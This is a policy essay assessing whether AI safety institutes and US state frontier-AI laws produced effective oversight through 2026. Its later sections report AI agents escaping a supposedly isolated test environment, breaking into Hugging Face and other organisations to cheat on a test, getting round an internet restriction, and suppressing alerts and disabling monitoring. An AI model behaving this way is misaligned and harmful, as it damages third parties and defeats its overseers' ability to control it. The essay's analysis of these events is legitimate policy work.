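In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister joined more than 20 other leaders, including those of Canada and Australia, in calling for compulsory pre-release testing by qualified evaluators with enough access to do the job. The leaders also wanted countries in every region to be able to get trusted evaluations, and asked UN members to consider an international institution that would set standards and check compliance (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). In October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security,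 K Shanmugam, asked companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong (CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). Anthropic promised to share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to the company.

Governments don't agree on how far to go, either. At a meeting on AI security hosted by France in November, Takaichi called international cooperation indispensable and promised to do more to exchange information and assess risks with other countries. Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that Japan then declined to sign the meeting's final text because it didn't want to commit to a particular approach yet.

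A country can therefore borrow much of its testing method and, if it trusts its partners, some of their conclusions. It still needs a few people of its own who can repeat a test in the local language, notice when a partner's result doesn't apply at home, and ask a developer the right questions. Thirty people may be enough, provided they aren't also responsible for securing computers across the government.

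## Whether attention and expertise led to effective policy

By late 2026, several governments employed people who could test an advanced model, and the EU and China could also keep one off the market. No government had skilled staff, early access to models, a large budget, freedom to publish and legal power all at once. This table compares six governments on the questions asked at the start.

| Body | People | Access to models | Money | Freedom to publish | Legal power | Observed effect |
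|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Over 200 staff, about 90 of them technical | Voluntary, often before release | £66 million in 2025–26 | Publishes some results | None | Developers repaired safeguards; ministers warned businesses |
| US centre | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff | Voluntary | $10 million a year, plus a loan | No public model assessments since June 2026 | None | Some repairs before release; little influence on the main decisions of 2026 |
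| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, about 40 in the safety unit | Can demand it since August 2026 | €46.5 million to set up | Yes, but must protect trade secrets | Can fine developers and withdraw models | Formal questions and two investigations |
| China's regulators and state laboratories | Spread across many bodies | Companies must file assessments of public chatbots | Not public | Laboratories publish some tests; regulators don't publish companies' assessments | Can keep chatbots off the market | Delayed releases in 2023, mainly over content |
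| Japan's institute | 31, some shared | Not given | ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget | Publishes guides | None | Guidance for companies |
| Singapore's institute | Not given | Agreements with three developers | S$50 million from October 2022, for all digital trust research | Publishes tests and tools | None | Businesses test their own AI applications |

The European figure comes from Araujo and colleagues, who collected the institutes' budgets in 2024. Some of the other sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so only the British and American ones are easy to compare. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre's budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The ratios differ mainly because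 Transformer adds $5 million a year from a federal loan to the American total.

Congress gave the centre $10 million a year for three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If the British Treasury spreads its new money evenly over three years, the British institute will have about 13 times as much each year. These figures exclude whatever the National Security Agency (NSA) spends on its own tests, so the gap in total spending between the two countries' efforts is probably smaller.

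The institutes' published results differ in the same direction. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. But companies choose whom to credit, and the American centre may have made discoveries it couldn't publish.

### Three meanings of "effective"

Three tests of whether a policy is effective, from least to most demanding, are whether a rule or programme exists, whether developers comply with it, and whether harm or the risk of harm falls.

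Governments have done a great deal since 2023 if judged by whether rules exist, which is easy to check. But some rules didn't last, such as President Biden's reporting requirement for AI companies, which survived for less than 15 months.

The most detailed figures on compliance concern the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly shown they were doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%. A low score may mean that a company did little or that it kept its work private. The White House had set up no way to find out which, and it had worded some commitments so vaguely that it was unclear what a company had to do to keep them.

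Legal duties should produce better evidence, because a regulator can question companies and punish false answers. But compliance in the EU seems patchy so far. The AI Office had to write to more than 30 companies about missing or inadequate summaries of their training data.

Some evidence suggests that testing reduces particular risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, cites safety problems that British and American testers found and developers fixed before release. Each fix makes one kind of misuse harder, but models became much better at hacking over the same period, so the total risk could have risen even as safeguards improved. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break instead of ten minutes makes people safer only if the model behind it hasn't become much more dangerous.

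Counting disasters can't show whether policy was effective either. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards. That agency can check its work against tens of thousands of road deaths a year. But if an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, it will probably not happen for decades, whether or not anyone tests the models.

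### Do test results change what officials do?

Supporters of the institutes usually assume that expertise works by giving officials facts: testers measure a danger and tell ministers, who then act on it. The best examples are British, such as the letter ministers sent to businesses after the Mythos Preview test. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer reported that the institute helps regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

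The institute's findings have had much less influence on legislation. The institute published increasingly worrying results from 2024 to 2026, but these were not enough to produce a law, and ministers went from promising a bill to considering a range of options. They may have had good reasons, such as keeping American companies' cooperation.

The American centre had even less influence on the biggest decisions of 2026. In June, the administration barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle between people with access to the president,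 including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

That account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work. Still, the account is consistent with the centre's other troubles that year. The centre's parent department, Commerce, had the power to restrict the models, and officials used it without giving much weight to their own testers.

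### Events as the cause of policy

Another explanation is that governments act when something frightens them. *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (Expansión, May 2026), based partly on reporting by the news agency AFP, concluded that Mythos had apparently triggered the Trump administration's turn towards testing. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Trump signed his order on voluntary testing in June.

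Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, described this pattern to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", biologists' term for long stable periods interrupted by rapid change. In politics, little may happen for years, until a new ability or an accident scares people and legislators act quickly. The events of 2023 also fit, since Britain recruited its testers only after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings that followed.

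But officials often need experts to help them recognise an event. Nobody can tell how well a model hacks just by looking at it. Governments knew that Mythos was dangerous because Anthropic had tested the model and explained why it was holding it back, and the British institute could then check what the model could do. American media also reported that the NSA was testing it. Without such work, Mythos might have looked like just another product with exaggerated claims.

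Events also explain the timing of a policy better than its content. The American, British and European responses to Mythos differed because the three governments had different powers and different ideas about regulation.

### Do institutes replace regulation?

Critics have also argued that safety institutes can make effective policy less likely. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues described concerns that officials who work closely with companies might begin to serve the companies' interests, a problem known as regulatory capture, and that voluntary testing might reduce support for binding rules.

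They suggested that institutes should be open about their work and focus on research, standards and cooperation, leaving enforcement to other agencies. They also saw an argument for putting experts and regulators in one agency, since people who understand the technology can write better rules. Most of the institutes were less than a year old, so there was little evidence about which arrangement worked.

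More recent work supports the concern about dependence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes developers that limit outside evaluators' access to information and demand results at very short notice. Evaluators have to keep a company's goodwill because the company usually decides whether to invite them or pays for their work. Most of this evidence concerns private organisations. A state institute has its own budget and government backing, but it has the same problem with access, as Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute showed.

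It is less clear that institutes have replaced regulation. In March 2023, before its taskforce existed, Britain chose not to propose an AI law, so the institute can't have caused that decision. The institute's leaders later supported giving it a basis in law, and the EU has both a testing office and binding rules. But British ministers could point to the voluntary system while they put off legislation.

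### American states that passed laws without a testing institute

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI without first setting up an institute to test models, so governments don't need such a body in order to legislate.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but did not become law. It would have required developers of large models to test them and take safety precautions. Critics said the bill relied too much on the amount of compute used in training to decide which models it covered. In a review of state legislation, the Carnegie Endowment summarised their argument that a compute threshold could become out of date, covering ordinary models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities.

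Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a group of experts to recommend something better, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The group proposed "trust but verify", an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while officials get the means to check. Newsom signed SB 53, a new bill along these lines, in September 2025.

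SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes developers' duties under the law. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report their safety assessments when they release a model. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

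Technology companies also influenced SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill and gave up provisions on safety and liability after the industry lobbied them. The experts may have helped California write a more adaptable law, but it probably passed partly because it required less of developers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws are nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois added an important requirement that large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check their compliance. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*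 notes that the auditors must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts of interest. Repeat violations can cost a company up to $3 million.

The states have gone some way towards creating a national standard, which Congress has not done. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that developers are likely to follow the strictest common rules everywhere, and OpenAI has endorsed this process, calling it "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds growing agreement on published safety plans, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

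These laws are strong evidence that a legislature can act without a permanent team of testers, but weaker evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because California drew on the governor's group of experts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Starting with transparency is reasonable under uncertainty, but the state still needs people who can notice what is missing from a company's safety plan.

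California began looking for technical experts after it passed the law. In November 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Michael Chen joined the state's emergency services office after helping Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others write *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out such laws. One of his co-writers went to Anthropic and one of the guide's advisers went to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies for the same people.

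The EU also wrote its law first and recruited later. In these cases, policy created a need for expertise, whereas supporters of the institutes usually describe expertise leading to policy. It is too early to say whether the state laws work. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and most duties under the Illinois law begin a year later. The Carnegie guide warns that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

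### When AI agents broke into other organisations

The incidents of summer 2026 tested these laws and institutes. The best documented was the attack on Hugging Face. According to California's later lawsuit, about 700 OpenAI agents carried it out over roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for a hacking test because it thought the test environment was isolated. The agents got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers. There they looked for information that would help them cheat on the test.

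Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported, and disclosed it on 16 July. By its own account, OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Another OpenAI case took longer to become public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says OpenAI's models allegedly obtained private data from Australian government websites in June, but news that a model had hacked an Australian site holding health statistics emerged only in September.

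California's 15-day reporting rule may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, so the state might have been able to argue that the rule applied. But OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, seems to have thought the law had a gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for incidents like this one.

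The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In late August, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. By pausing, the companies risked falling behind competitors.

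### How officials responded to the break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face gave politicians a new argument for existing proposals. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte told a congressional hearing that the attack showed how urgent the American centre's work was, though his bill still offered the centre far less money than he thought it needed.

On 4 September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators who had written the three state laws, asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outsiders checking that they kept to it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they didn't see the pact as a substitute for government action.

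Other governments used their existing powers. The European Commission threatened a recall and opened investigations, British ministers increased the institute's budget, and Trump obtained a page of voluntary promises. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to IBTimes UK. He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. His office said that OpenAI hadn't answered detailed questions about the incidents.

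Bonta based the suit on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to fine each defendant $2,500 for every proven violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted 80 of those cases as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change how the company works would matter far more.

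OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had worked openly to understand what happened and would keep sharing information with the state. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

These incidents exposed a weakness in how governments had used their experts. Safety institutes had mainly tried to examine models before release, but the agents attacked Hugging Face while a company was still testing them internally. Even an excellent pre-release evaluation may come too late to prevent such an attack. SB 53 requires large developers to report on risks from internal use, but the state depends on the company's own assessment. To detect a runaway agent in time, officials would need to know how a developer monitors its models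 during training and whether the monitoring works.

The response hadn't solved the technical problem by the time California sued. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting this, since nobody outside the company could otherwise have known. But the report doesn't show whether such failures are becoming less common or OpenAI is getting better at finding them.

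### The missing comparison

Researchers can't directly test whether the institutes made anyone safer, because that would require comparing the world with a similar one in which the institutes didn't exist. Comparing countries is a poor substitute.

A study that compared countries with and without an AI safety institute could find no difference in safety even if the British institute had made everybody safer, because the same few companies supply much of the world. When OpenAI repairs a safeguard because of a British test, users in Kenya benefit as much as users in Britain. Governments that set up institutes were also more worried about AI to begin with, so any stricter policies that followed might have come from that worry and not from the institutes.

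In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of overseeing AI, including the EU AI Act, the British institute and companies' voluntary commitments, on qualities such as accountability and the ability to correct mistakes. Oversight often looked weaker where the AI was more capable. But the arrangements for the most capable models were also among the weakest in design, and Rost acknowledged a similar problem, that six cases couldn't show whether capability or design was responsible. He made all the ratings himself, so he offered his findings as ideas for others to test.

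Institutes and developers could produce better evidence without waiting for a disaster. Before an institute starts testing, the developer could write down its release plan and intended safeguards. Afterwards, the two could publish how many serious problems the testers found, how many the developer already knew about and how many it fixed. Even without technical details, these figures would show how often testing changed a decision.

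The different starting dates of the state laws may not offer another test, even though Illinois will require audits in 2028 and California does not. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects developers to adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere, and if they do, their models will be the same in both states.
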